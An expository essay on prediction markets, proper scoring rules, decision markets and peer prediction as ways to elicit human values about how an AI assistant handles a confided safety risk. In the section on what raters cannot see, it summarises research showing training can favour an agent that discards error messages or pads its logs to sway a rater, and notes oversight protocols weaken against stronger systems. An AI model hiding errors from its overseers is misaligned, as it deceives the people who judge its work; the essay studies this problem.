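# Information markets for eliciting human values about AI behaviour, and their recursive forms

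## What is an information market, and why use one to learn what people want from an AI?

An information market pays people or machines for what they know. In some of these markets, participants bet. A trader who knows something about a future event buys or sells contracts on it, and her trades move the price. In others, participants sell the information itself, such as a test result or a written report, to somebody who has a decision to make. Economists developed the theory of both kinds mostly for questions of fact. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, now ask whether the same kinds of payment could reveal what people would want an AI system to do, and what they would want if they knew more, neither of which anybody can look up.

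Suppose an adult tells an AI assistant about a serious risk to her safety and asks it to keep the matter private. Should the assistant tell her family? She may be left alone with the danger if it doesn't, but if it does, she and everyone who hears of it may stop telling the assistant anything, and her family may be part of the trouble.

Doctors and psychotherapists have long had an answer to a similar question. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) describes their rule of confidentiality, whose exceptions generally let them warn someone who can prevent a serious and often imminent harm, as long as they disclose only what that requires. The analogy is loose because no professional with a duty of confidentiality takes part in a conversation with an AI, and automated systems typically screen it first.

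OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a partial answer. An adult user can name one other adult as a contact. If automated monitoring later picks up talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained reviewers then look at the situation, and if they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice without chat details. This works only if the user has already set up the feature. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter asked around and found that she, her editor and several other users had never received an alert about it. The harder case, in which a user has said "tell nobody" and nobody asked her earlier, therefore remains open.

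### Bets on information and sales of information

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay according to an outcome. One contract might pay $1 if, among users in this position whose families received a notice, fewer than one in twenty needed emergency care within a month. If it trades at 80 cents, one can read the price as a probability of 0.8. People can bet on a question only if it has a settlement, which is the event or verdict that determines what each contract pays.

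A market for information goods has no bet in it. Someone with a decision to make, say the company that writes the assistant's privacy rules, buys a review of the research on what happens after families learn of such a risk. The value of information, in the economists' sense, is the improvement that the review brings to the decision, less its price. A review that leaves the rule as it was has a value below zero, because the buyer has still paid for it. (The buyer also cannot tell what the review is worth without reading it, and once she has read it she has little reason to pay.)

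*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) uses "information markets" to mean betting markets, while *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses the term for the sale of information to a buyer. The difference matters because the two kinds of market have different requirements. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh observe that a payer can price information by comparing it with the truth if the truth will come out. Otherwise, the price has to rest on the judgement of human buyers or evaluators.

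### Paying for an honest probability

One obvious way to reward an expert for a forecast encourages her to exaggerate. Suppose she receives 100 points multiplied by the probability she stated for whatever actually happens, and she believes the contract above will pay with probability 0.8. If she states 0.8, she expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 points. If she states 1, she expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 points.

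A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. It is a payment for a stated probability that is highest in expectation when the statement is honest, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. The logarithmic rule, which the statistician I. J. Good introduced in 1952, is strictly proper. It pays

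a + b ln r,

where r is the probability that the expert gave to the outcome that occurred, and the payer chooses the constants a and b, with b above zero. If she believes that a yes has probability p and states r, she expects

a + b [p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)].

The slope of this expression in r is b [p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)]. It is positive when r is below p, zero when r equals p and negative when r is above p, so her expected payment is highest when she states her true belief. With a = 0, b = 100 and a belief of 0.8, she expects −50.0 from stating 0.8, −54.5 from stating 0.9 and −69.3 from stating 0.5. These payments are negative because logarithms of probabilities below 1 are negative, so the payer sets the constant a high enough to make taking part worthwhile. Someone who states 1 and is wrong faces an infinite loss, which discourages people from overstating their confidence.

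The argument assumes that the expert cares only about her expected payment. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) states that this requires her to be indifferent to risk and to value a dollar equally whether or not the event happens. Paying in lottery tickets can in theory deal with risk aversion. An expert's personal stake in the event is harder to deal with here, because the people who know most about the user's situation are her relatives, who care what happens to her.

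### One price from many people

A payer who asks ten experts in this way gets ten probabilities and must pay for each one. Formulas for merging the probabilities into one have a poor record. Hanson's 2003 paper cites results in which pairs of apparently reasonable requirements force such a formula to copy one expert and ignore the rest. An ordinary betting market produces a single price, but each trade needs someone to take the other side. If only one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing, nobody will trade with her, so the price never reflects her knowledge.

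Hanson's market scoring rule deals with both difficulties. The market always shows a current probability. Anyone may replace it with a new one if she pays the score for the old probability and receives the score for her own. Under the logarithmic version, she receives a net payment of b ln(new/old), where "old" and "new" are the market's probabilities, before and after her trade, for the outcome that occurred.

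If b, which determines the market's liquidity, is 100 and the price starts at 0.5, a trader who moves the probability of yes to 0.8 earns 100 ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0 if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, she loses 91.6, because she moved the probability of no from 0.5 to 0.2. If she believes the probability of yes is 0.8, her expected gain is 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = 19.3. If she had moved the price to 0.9 while still believing 0.8, her expected gain would have been 14.8. Another trader, who believes the probability is 0.6, then moves the price back down from 0.8.

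| | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 | +47.0 | −91.6 |
| Trader who moves the price from 0.8 to 0.6 | −28.8 | +69.3 |
| What the sponsor pays in total | 18.2 | −22.3 |

The sponsor pays only for the difference between the opening and closing prices, however many people traded in between. In this example, she makes money if the answer is no. She loses the most, 100 ln 2 = 69.3, if the closing price gives the right answer a probability of 1. With N possible outcomes that start out equally likely, the most she can lose is b ln N (*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, 2010). *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) treats this loss as the cost of gathering information, which is sensible because the sponsor is buying an estimate. With a larger b, traders earn more for each correction and the sponsor can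 lose more.

According to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), the honesty result holds for a risk-neutral trader who is myopic, meaning she cares only about the reward for the present step. But a trader who plans to come back may do better by misleading the others and then correcting them later at a profit.

Most commercial prediction markets with heavy trading match buyers with sellers directly instead of using an automated market maker. Polymarket, one of the largest, switched from an automated market maker to direct matching, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes. A subsidised market maker is useful where traders are scarce. They are likely to be scarce for questions about how an assistant should treat one kind of confidence, since there are thousands of such questions and few would attract many traders.

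Information markets have a good early record on questions of fact, though the evidence is thin in places. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which take small bets on US elections, were more accurate than the major polls in 451 of the just under 600 comparisons that Hanson cites. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight, but that is a small sample. In all these cases, someone could later check the answer. Hanson makes this a condition of the whole method, saying that people must someday be able to verify the variables with little controversy. Whether the assistant should have told the user's family does not seem to meet that condition.

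### What a human rater cannot see

Developers can already teach an assistant what people want without a market, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show a rater two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a rater would prefer. Then they adjust the assistant so that its replies score well with the reward model.

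In the case of the user and her family, the assistant might promise secrecy in one reply and say in the other that it is messaging her brother. The rater sees only the conversation, so she does not know whether the brother is a help or a threat, or how people in this position usually fare after a relative finds out. The rater's choice still goes into the reward model, which then affects how the assistant treats everyone.

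*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) uses deliberately simple examples to show how training is affected when a rater sees only part of what an AI does. In these examples, an agent runs commands on a user's computer while the rater sees only a log. If the rater thinks a clean log is unlikely to conceal an error, training favours an agent that discards its error messages. If she is too suspicious of a short log, training favours an agent that adds detail she would rather not read, because otherwise she would underrate its work. These results are theoretical and don't estimate how often developers meet the problem, but they show that it can arise even when the rater is honest.

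The general problem is scalable oversight, or how to judge the output of an AI that knows more than its judge. Definitions have shifted in emphasis from making effective use of limited human oversight in training (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) to supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which quotes both definitions, reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Having another AI do the rating is cheaper than hiring people, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that machine labels can be brittle or open to exploitation. It also cites an experiment in which Engels and colleagues tested oversight protocols on four games and found that every protocol became less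 successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

A rater who faces a better-informed AI is in much the same position as a buyer who faces a better-informed seller, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh build their work on this parallel. The rating or the price reflects what the person wants given the little she knows. Economists have long studied how to pay for knowledge that the payer lacks, and some of what they learned may carry over to rating AI.

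### What she believes, what she wants, what she would want

"Finding out what people want" covers several tasks, and a mechanism can be good at one and useless for another.

Scoring rules are suited to eliciting beliefs about facts, such as whether notifying the family lowers the chance of serious harm within a month. The answer doesn't depend on whether anyone likes it, and somebody could establish it with enough cases and a careful comparison.

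One can elicit a person's present preference by listening to her. The user has said that she wants the matter kept private, and no fact about outcomes can make that report false. Even a market price of 0.95 on the claim that telling families is beneficial would not show that she wants her family told.

An informed preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts she is now missing. She may think her family would read the whole conversation, when they would get two lines asking them to check in, or she may not know that her brother already suspects. Knowing this, she might agree to a message. Or she might still refuse, in which case her present and informed preferences are the same, but the assistant could not have known that from her first refusal alone.

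The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that in focus groups she and her colleagues ran, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. It is easier to record a choice made calmly than an informed one, but a calm person may know as little as a distressed one about what a notice would contain.

### Extrapolated volition

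In AI alignment, the idea of acting on a preference that a person does not yet hold is called extrapolated volition. Discussions of it usually start from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so handing Fred the empty box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

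The proposal goes on to say that a future superintelligent AI should carry out what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further in one another's company, as far as those wishes agree. Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument. At long distance, she would find her own volition incomprehensible. He calls a volition that contradicts itself a muddle. For example, a user's volition is muddled if she would be furious if the assistant told her brother, and equally furious to learn afterwards that it had kept silent.

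Yudkowsky gives different answers for people and for machines on whether to act against someone's stated wish. He thinks people extrapolate badly and are too fond of meddling in someone else's life for that person's good. A friend should therefore do only what Fred would readily agree to, and should accept his refusal if he has heard the argument and still says no. Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a genie, his stand-in for a very powerful machine. He thinks a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous, then grants it because Fred insists, has done something close to murder. An assistant talking to a worried user is somewhere between a friend and a genie, and the essay gives no rule for that case.

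The text is also a poor guide to its author's later views. According to a note in its opening lines, a new insight made it out of date within two days. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately, because it confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good world to live in. The same entry lists the possibility that human values would not converge at all.

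Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use the same name for a narrower idea. Their buyer has a decision to make and a fixed measure of how good each result would be for her. The AI has a body of information, K. Ideally, it would give her the piece of information that most improves her decision, net of its price, with the improvement judged using everything in K. They describe this as asking what the buyer would do if she were as smart as the AI, but the formula changes only what she knows, not her values or her powers of reasoning. This corresponds roughly to "knew more" in Yudkowsky's list and leaves out becoming a better person or growing up further. If the user's refusal comes from shame that she would rather not feel, the shame stays fixed under this definition.

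That is a real loss, but what remains is precise enough to do mathematics with, and it stays closer to the short distances at which Yudkowsky would trust one person to act for another. The AI cannot show her everything it knows, K, because, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note, K would be far too large. It must pick out the few facts about notices, brothers and outcomes that bear on her choice, and whoever pays for the selection has not seen the facts left out.

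## Can people bet on what an AI should do?

No later event will settle whether the assistant should have told the user's family, so the sponsor of a prediction market can appoint a panel to decide. The panel gets the record of the case and plenty of time, and votes on the question months later. A contract pays $1 if the vote is yes, and anyone who studies the case today can bet on how the panel will vote. This meets Hanson's requirement of a checkable answer, which also appears in his *Issues In Information Market Design*, only in a narrow sense, because people can check how the panel voted but not whether it was right.

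The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz defended such bets in his 2008 book *Predictocracy* and called them normative markets. In his version, as *Michael Abramowicz, Guest-Blogging* summarises it, traders forecast the judgement of one decision maker whom the organisers will pick at random from a group.

The sponsor has to decide in advance who can sit on the panel and what its members will read, especially whether they learn how things turned out. If the brother became violent after he received a notice, a panel that knows this may condemn a decision that was sensible when it was made. A sponsor would therefore withhold the outcome to find out what the assistant should do with the information it has, but reveal it to find out what a better-informed person would have chosen.

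### Sending only a sample to the panel

Careful panels are slow and expensive, and an assistant faces cases like this one all the time. In *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, described a cheaper way to moderate forum comments. Each comment gets its own small prediction market, which its author must open with a bet that the comment is good. Each upvote or downvote is a further bet that moves the price, and the forum displays comments with higher prices more prominently. In 1% of cases, a panel rates the comment and its rating settles the bets. In the rest, nothing further happens.

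In a later version, Buterin's *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, the panel starts as a single moderator called Doug, who may have time to inspect fewer than one post in ten thousand. People who bet on posts he doesn't inspect get their money back. Since bettors can't tell beforehand which posts Doug will inspect, they have a reason to bet carefully on all of them.

Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, proposed making the same kind of prediction with machine learning. A trusted moderator judges a limited number of comments, and a model learns to predict her judgements, partly from ordinary users' votes. The forum then acts on the predictions. This "virtual moderation" works much like a reward model, but the judgements it imitates can be slower and better considered than a rater's quick choice between two replies. An attacker with many accounts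 could manipulate it by voting in a fixed pattern on comments that the moderator is sure to hide, then repeating the pattern to get a comment they dislike hidden. If votes were bets, the attacker would risk losing money on that last step.

One reader replied to Buterin's later post that AI agents could compete to predict the moderator. Deep Funding, an experiment Buterin backed that began in late 2024, has a similar design. Models compete to estimate how much credit each open-source software project deserves for the success of the projects that depend on it. Human jurors compare a small sample of the projects, and the contest rewards the models whose estimates best fit the jurors' comparisons. Because Deep Funding is about dividing money among software projects, even an excellent fit would not show whether models can predict what a panel would think of an assistant's behaviour.

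### What sampling costs

Sampling saves the panel's time but reduces a trader's expected gain. The trader in the earlier example, who believed 0.8 and moved the price there from 0.5, expected to gain 19.3 points. If the panel settles only 5% of cases and all other bets are void, she expects 0.05 × 19.3 = 0.97 points. Moving the price to 0.8 is still her best choice, because the same factor multiplies her expected gain at every price. But if she had to spend an hour reading follow-up studies to reach her belief, and valued that hour at 5 points, the reading would no longer be worthwhile, as it would be in a market that always settles.

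The sponsor can restore the reward by making b twenty times larger. Her expected loss stays the same as if she had settled every case at the old b, because she now pays in only one case in twenty. But her worst loss in that case rises from 69.3 to 1,386 points, and a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 and turns out to be wrong loses 1,833 points instead of 91.6. People who have modest savings or dislike risk may stay away.

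Choosing which cases the panel reviews by how their markets trade can spoil the incentive to be honest. A sponsor might want the panel to focus on cases that divide the traders, and Buterin suggests making the chance of review proportional to the amount of betting. Suppose that the panel takes 20% of the markets that close between 0.3 and 0.7, and 5% of the rest. If the trader above is the last to trade and moves the price to 0.8, she expects 0.97 points as before. If she stops at 0.7, she gains an average of only 16.7 points in a settled case, but the case is four times as likely to be settled, so she expects 3.34. The price will therefore understate what she knows. The sponsor can prevent this by dividing each payment by the probability that the panel would take the case, which brings the two expectations back to 19.3 and 16.7.

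Easy cases cause a different problem. Buterin's later scheme has no subsidy, so people who bet that a post is spam earn nothing if nobody bets the other way. A developer who had run the model experimentally on a Reddit forum expected this to be the main problem, since nobody would defend most spam and betting against it would still cost something. A subsidised market maker would pay for those bets, but Buterin points out in the same discussion that a spammer could then post rubbish and collect the subsidy by betting against it. Similarly, someone could coax an AI assistant into an awful reply and then bet that the panel will condemn it. To prevent this, a sponsor who subsidises these markets would need to choose the cases herself.

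### What the price forecasts

A trader who thinks the assistant should have kept quiet, but expects the panel to disagree, makes money by betting on the panel's verdict, so the price reflects her beliefs about the panel rather than her own values. For this reason, Buterin would limit his scheme to posts that are unambiguously spam, scams or otherwise malicious. Whether to break a confidence is highly subjective, and in more subjective cases, he writes, it is important that a voting system polls the community's opinion rather than predicting what some moderator will say.

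The forecast is still worth having if the assistant ought to follow the panel's considered judgement, but its value then depends heavily on the panel. Members who can bet, or tell their friends how they intend to vote, can cheat the other traders, so Buterin wants a panel too large to collude in practice. Outsiders may also put pressure on the panel. Abramowicz argues that they will do so less if the verdict comes after the decision, because an interest group gains little by keeping its promises to evaluators once the policy is fixed. *Predictocracy (part 1)* (2008), a review of his book, accepts that this will sometimes happen, but predicts that in many cases the evaluator will effectively belong to the interest group. That could easily be true of a panel that an AI company recruits and pays to judge its own assistant.

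The form of the verdict also changes what the price means. Suppose that 57% of the people eligible for the panel would, after reading the case, want the family told. If the contract pays according to the verdict of one randomly chosen person, as in Abramowicz's design, a well-informed price is 0.57. If it pays according to the majority on a panel of 101, the price should be about 0.92, because a panel of that size will usually side with the larger group. A developer could mistake 0.92 for near-unanimity, even though 43% of people disagree. Using a single verdict makes the outcome noisier for traders, but the developer can learn more from the price about how divided people are.

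### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson, whose market scoring rule appeared earlier, would settle bets without human verdicts. In futarchy, his proposed form of government, voters and their representatives define success, and traders bet on which policies will bring more of it. *Futarchy* states the basic rule that a proposal becomes law when betting-market prices clearly indicate that it would increase expected national welfare. Hanson compares the price of welfare if the government adopts the proposal with the price if it does not. Both prices come from called-off bets, which are refunded if their condition fails. He describes futarchy as untried, and *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) works through thirty-three design issues.

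For the assistant, people might first agree on a measure of success, such as the share of users in danger who, six months later, are safe and say they would confide in the assistant again. Traders would then bet on the value of that measure under two policies. Under policy A, the assistant messages a relative. Under policy B, it keeps the secret and puts the user in touch with a crisis line.

Hanson and Abramowicz disagree about which method leads to worse mistakes. Abramowicz argues that a panel can judge small decisions whose effect on national welfare would never show up in the statistics, and can weigh things nobody knows how to measure. Hanson, in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, replies that traders who forecast a verdict must also forecast its errors. If the evaluators have illusions about what a policy does, the price will reflect them, and hindsight will remove few of them. He concedes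 that an explicit measure of welfare introduces some errors too, but expects them to be small in comparison.

His argument is about the biggest decisions, and he says that for smaller ones people may prefer rules that are quick and cheap, even if they are less accurate. Questions about an assistant's conduct are mostly small and numerous, which favours the panel. The measure is also harder to define here than for a nation, which can start from GDP. If users are safer under policy A but feel betrayed, someone has to decide how to weigh safety against betrayal, and that was much of what the developer hoped to learn. A developer could run both kinds of market on the same question. If traders expect policy A to do well on the measure but also expect a panel to condemn it, then either the measure leaves something out or the panel is going to overlook a benefit. The prices would not show which,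 but the developer would know to check for both.

### How a trader can profit from a bad decision

A decision market is a set of prediction markets, one for each option, whose prices guide the choice between the options. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows that payments which reward honesty in an ordinary prediction market can fail to do so in a decision market. Only the chosen option is tried, so only bets on that option pay out. A trader who finds an error in one option's price therefore profits from it only if the decision maker picks that option, even if it is a bad one.

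Suppose the market gives policy A a 0.30 chance of success and policy B a 0.65 chance, and the developer will adopt the policy with the higher closing price. The last trader knows that the true chances are 0.60 and 0.65. If she is honest, she moves A to 0.60 and leaves B alone. The developer adopts B, the bets on A are void, and she earns nothing for correcting a large error.

If she pushes A to 0.66 instead, the developer adopts A. She has overstated its chances slightly, but she still left the price much closer to the truth than she found it. Under the logarithmic rule she expects

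b [0.60 ln(0.66/0.30) + 0.40 ln(0.34/0.70)] = 0.184b,

and the developer has adopted the worse policy. There is an even better trick. She can move A honestly to 0.60 and knock B down to 0.59. The developer again adopts A, so her false bet on B is void and costs her nothing, and she expects 0.192b. Chen and colleagues use this second manoeuvre in their own example, in which an expert disparages the better of two job candidates because she has information to sell, so to speak, about the other.

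If the developer always adopts the policy with the higher price, no scoring rule can give every trader a strict reason to report what they believe. Chen and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with the proof for that decision rule and extend it to every decision rule that sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen. If two traders disagree only about an option that the developer is certain not to choose, no outcome can distinguish their beliefs, so no payment can give both of them a strict reason to be truthful.

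### Leaving part of the choice to chance

The developer can fix this problem by giving every option some chance of adoption and dividing each payment by the adopted option's chance. Suppose the developer adopts the policy with the higher price with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. If the last trader is honest, A has only a 5% chance of adoption, but her payment if it is adopted is twenty times larger. The two factors cancel, so she expects the same 0.192b whatever the chances are and gains nothing by influencing the choice. A false bet on B now lowers her expected payment, because the developer might adopt B.

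| Closing prices the last trader leaves | Policy with the higher price | Expected gain if the developer always adopts it | Expected gain with random choice and adjusted payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.60, B 0.65 (honest) | B | 0 | 0.192b |
| A 0.66, B 0.65 | A | 0.184b | 0.184b |
| A 0.60, B 0.59 | A | 0.192b | 0.184b |

Chen and colleagues prove that this works for any number of options and any strictly proper scoring rule, as long as each option has a positive chance of being chosen. The proof covers only myopic, risk-neutral traders, as does the honesty result for ordinary markets.

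The developer has to adopt what looks like the worse policy one time in twenty. She may also have to make very large payments. If A opens at 0.30, closes near 1, is adopted on its 5% chance and succeeds, she owes the traders about 24b. If its chance were 1%, she would owe about 120b, and the figure grows without limit as the chance approaches zero, although her expected payment does not change. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore calculate the smallest chance she can afford to give each option and assign the remaining probability to the one she prefers. If the minimum chances add up to more than 1, she can't afford the market.

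The paper acknowledges that a manager who promises to hire the slower candidate now and then is "simply not credible", because when the time comes she will want the faster one. In later work, Chen, Ruberry and Shnayder also study an easier request, in which the decision maker asks a single expert to recommend an action and doesn't need forecasts for every option. This loses the market's main advantage, which is combining what many people know.

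An AI developer has one advantage over the manager because she makes the same kind of choice in thousands of conversations and can try every policy on a random share of them. Few users would object to randomizing the wording of a reply, but it is much harder to defend telling a frightened woman's brother because a random draw picked an option with a 5% chance.

### Honest traders and misleading prices

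Another objection to futarchy would hold even if every trader were honest. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight compares conditional prices with the observation that people with high vitamin D die less often. These people are also thinner and richer and smoke less, so the difference is weak evidence of what a supplement would do. A price for success given a policy is likewise a conditional probability, and it can differ from the probability of success if someone imposes the policy. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same objection earlier, using an American presidential election as its example.

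The gap can be large. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of having enough trained reviewers, and traders can't observe whether it does. With enough reviewers, 80% of users do well under either policy, and without them 40% do. The company adopts policy A 90% of the time if it has enough reviewers and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Traders then correctly price success given A at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, and success given B at 0.44. The policies are equally good, but A looks 32 percentage points better because its adoption is a sign that the company has enough reviewers.

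In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. They do in the example, because a policy's adoption by coin toss reveals nothing about staffing, so both prices are 0.60. The company could also promise to look only at the closing prices, so that its private knowledge of its staff no longer affects the choice. But if it then always adopts the policy with the higher price, it is again exposed to the trader who pushes A to 0.66. Random choice solves both problems, so it seems the better answer, but as with sampling, only a fraction of bets count. If bets count only in the 5% of cases decided by coin toss, a trader's expected reward falls to a twentieth unless the stakes rise twentyfold.

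So Hanson is right that the flaw can be fixed, but as his critics point out, ordinary called-off bets don't include the fix. How serious the flaw is depends on whether the decision maker can tolerate random choices. A company testing two phrasings can do so more easily than a government deciding whether to go to war.

Bets on a panel's verdict can avoid this difficulty, because the panel's members can read both replies, including the one the assistant never sent, and say which they would have wanted. Bets on both replies can then be settled, whichever one the assistant sent, so the developer doesn't have to betray a confidence at random to give traders a reason to bet honestly. However, the panel cannot see what the unsent reply would have led to, so its members have to guess at, for example, the effects of involving a brother or a crisis line.

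## Can honest judgements be rewarded when nothing will settle the question?

Betting on a panel's verdict requires someone to convene a panel, and traders may wait months for it to vote. A developer could instead ask ordinary raters what they think of an AI's reply and pay each rater according to what the others say. This requires no verdict, but the developer has to find a payment rule that leads raters to report their own opinions rather than their guesses at the popular one.

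Paying raters for agreeing with each other isn't enough to reward honest judgements. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%. A dissatisfied buyer should think less of the product, but she should still put the probability that the next buyer will be satisfied at 0.54. If the shop pays her for matching the next review, she will write a favourable one.

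Peer prediction instead pays people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. The buyer still says only whether she was satisfied. The shop works out what her answer implies about the next buyer's answer and pays her for the accuracy of that forecast. A bad review lowers the forecast chance that the next review will be good, but it doesn't commit her to predicting a bad one, so she has no financial reason to hide her dissatisfaction.

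### Two raters and one reply

Suppose two raters separately read the reply in which the assistant says it is messaging the user's brother, and each privately finds it acceptable or unacceptable. The developer knows from past ratings that a rater finds such replies acceptable with probability 0.6. If one rater finds the reply acceptable, the chance that the other does too is 0.7. If she finds it unacceptable, the chance is 0.45. (These figures would arise if 60% of such replies were of a kind that 80% of raters accept, and the rest were of a kind that only 30% accept.)

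Each rater sends the developer one word, without seeing what the other sent. The developer turns "acceptable" into a forecast of 0.7 that the other rater will say "acceptable", and turns "unacceptable" into a forecast of 0.45. She then pays

1 − (x − q)²,

where q is the forecast, and x is 1 if the other rater said "acceptable" and 0 otherwise. This is a proper scoring rule, so a rater expects the most when q matches what she really believes about the other.

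Consider the case from the side of a rater who found the reply acceptable and trusts the other rater to be honest. If she reports that it was acceptable, she expects 1 − 0.7 × 0.3² − 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.79. If she lies, the developer uses the forecast of 0.45, and she expects 1 − 0.7 × 0.55² − 0.3 × 0.45² = 0.7275.

| What the rater privately found | Expected score if she is honest | Expected score if she lies |
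|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.79 | 0.7275 |
| Unacceptable | 0.7525 | 0.69 |

Lying costs a rater 0.0625 in both rows, the square of the difference between 0.7 and 0.45. If one rater's opinion revealed little about the other's, the two forecasts would be close together and a lie would cost almost nothing. The developer can make lying costlier by multiplying every payment by a constant. Miller and colleagues also use this multiplier to make careful reading worth the effort, and to outweigh a rater's outside interest in a particular answer, as long as the developer can put an upper bound on what that interest is worth.

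### Raters who never read the reply

If one rater is honest, the other does best by being honest too. This makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only her own behaviour, but there are other equilibria. If a rater expects the other to say "acceptable" whatever the reply, her best answer is also "acceptable", and she earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 for certain. Two honest raters earn 0.775 each on average. Even two raters who always say "unacceptable" earn 0.7975 each, so in this example raters earn more by always giving the same answer, whichever it is, than by judging the reply honestly.

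Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, and it is the main objection to peer prediction. Miller and colleagues suggest funding each rater's payment out of the others' payments, so that the raters as a group cannot profit from collusion. But then honest raters also gain nothing on average, and raters who skip the reading save the effort.

A developer with many cases has a better remedy, which is to compare raters' answers across them. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) reviews designs that do this for many similar tasks. In a simple version, which Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013, the developer pays a rater 1 if she agrees with a peer about a reply they have both read, and deducts 1 if her answer about a second reply matches the peer's answer about a third. Honest raters in the example agree about the same reply 64%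 of the time and about different replies 52% of the time, so they expect to earn 0.12 on average. Raters who all give the same answer about every reply match every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

Raters could still get paid under this design without judging anything. If they both said "unacceptable" whenever a reply mentioned a relative, their answers would match far more often on the same reply than on different replies, and the developer would be paying them to spot a word. Raters who copied the same AI model would also be paid. Srinivasan and colleagues say that experiments on peer prediction are few, that their results are mixed, and that much depends on details such as whether an uninformative equilibrium is available.

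### Paying for surprisingly common answers

In the two-rater example, the developer had to know the probabilities 0.7 and 0.45 before she could pay anyone. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, removes that requirement by asking each respondent for two things: her own answer, and her prediction of the share of respondents who will give each answer. A respondent who gives answer k scores

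ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, y is her own prediction, and α is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The first term is positive if her answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted on average. The second term rewards her for predicting the shares accurately.

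Suppose a reply is of a kind that only 30% of raters accept. Honest raters who accept it predict that 70% of raters will, and the others predict 45%. The geometric mean of the predictions is then 0.514 for "acceptable" and 0.459 for "unacceptable". Since 70% of raters actually answer "unacceptable", that answer earns ln(0.70/0.459) = 0.42 from the first term, while "acceptable" earns ln(0.30/0.514) = −0.54.

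A rater does not know which kind of reply she is reading, but her own reaction is evidence about it. Someone who finds the reply unacceptable has more reason than the average rater to think others find it unacceptable too. She therefore expects others to have underestimated how common her true opinion is. In the example, she expects 0.14 from the first term if she is honest and −0.31 if she lies. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium if there are enough respondents and they have a common prior, meaning they would all assign the same probabilities before reacting to the case.

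If everyone says "acceptable" and predicts that everyone will, both terms are zero and nobody earns anything. Honest respondents earn more than this on average if α is below 1, but if α equals 1 the scores always add up to zero, so the group as a whole gains nothing from being honest.

### Letting the last participant settle the bets

The truth serum leaves the developer with a pile of separate answers, whereas a prediction market would give her one price. Srinivasan and colleagues keep the price and do without the outcome. Their self-resolving market uses a version of Hanson's market scoring rule, with participants who arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome, so a participant who moved the probability of yes from p to q receives

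r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The last participant has seen what everybody else revealed and has some information of her own, so her forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. But someone who forecasts shortly before her could profit by misleading her. In one example from the paper, the first participant believes 0.49 and the second knows almost nothing. The first does much better by announcing 0.99, because the second will believe her and repeat it.

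The developer therefore pays the last k participants a flat fee and scores only the earlier ones. By the time the market closes, k people with their own information have weakened the effect of any lie a scored participant told. If the developer wants about 40 scored forecasts and k is 10, she gives the market a 1 in 50 chance of closing after each forecast.

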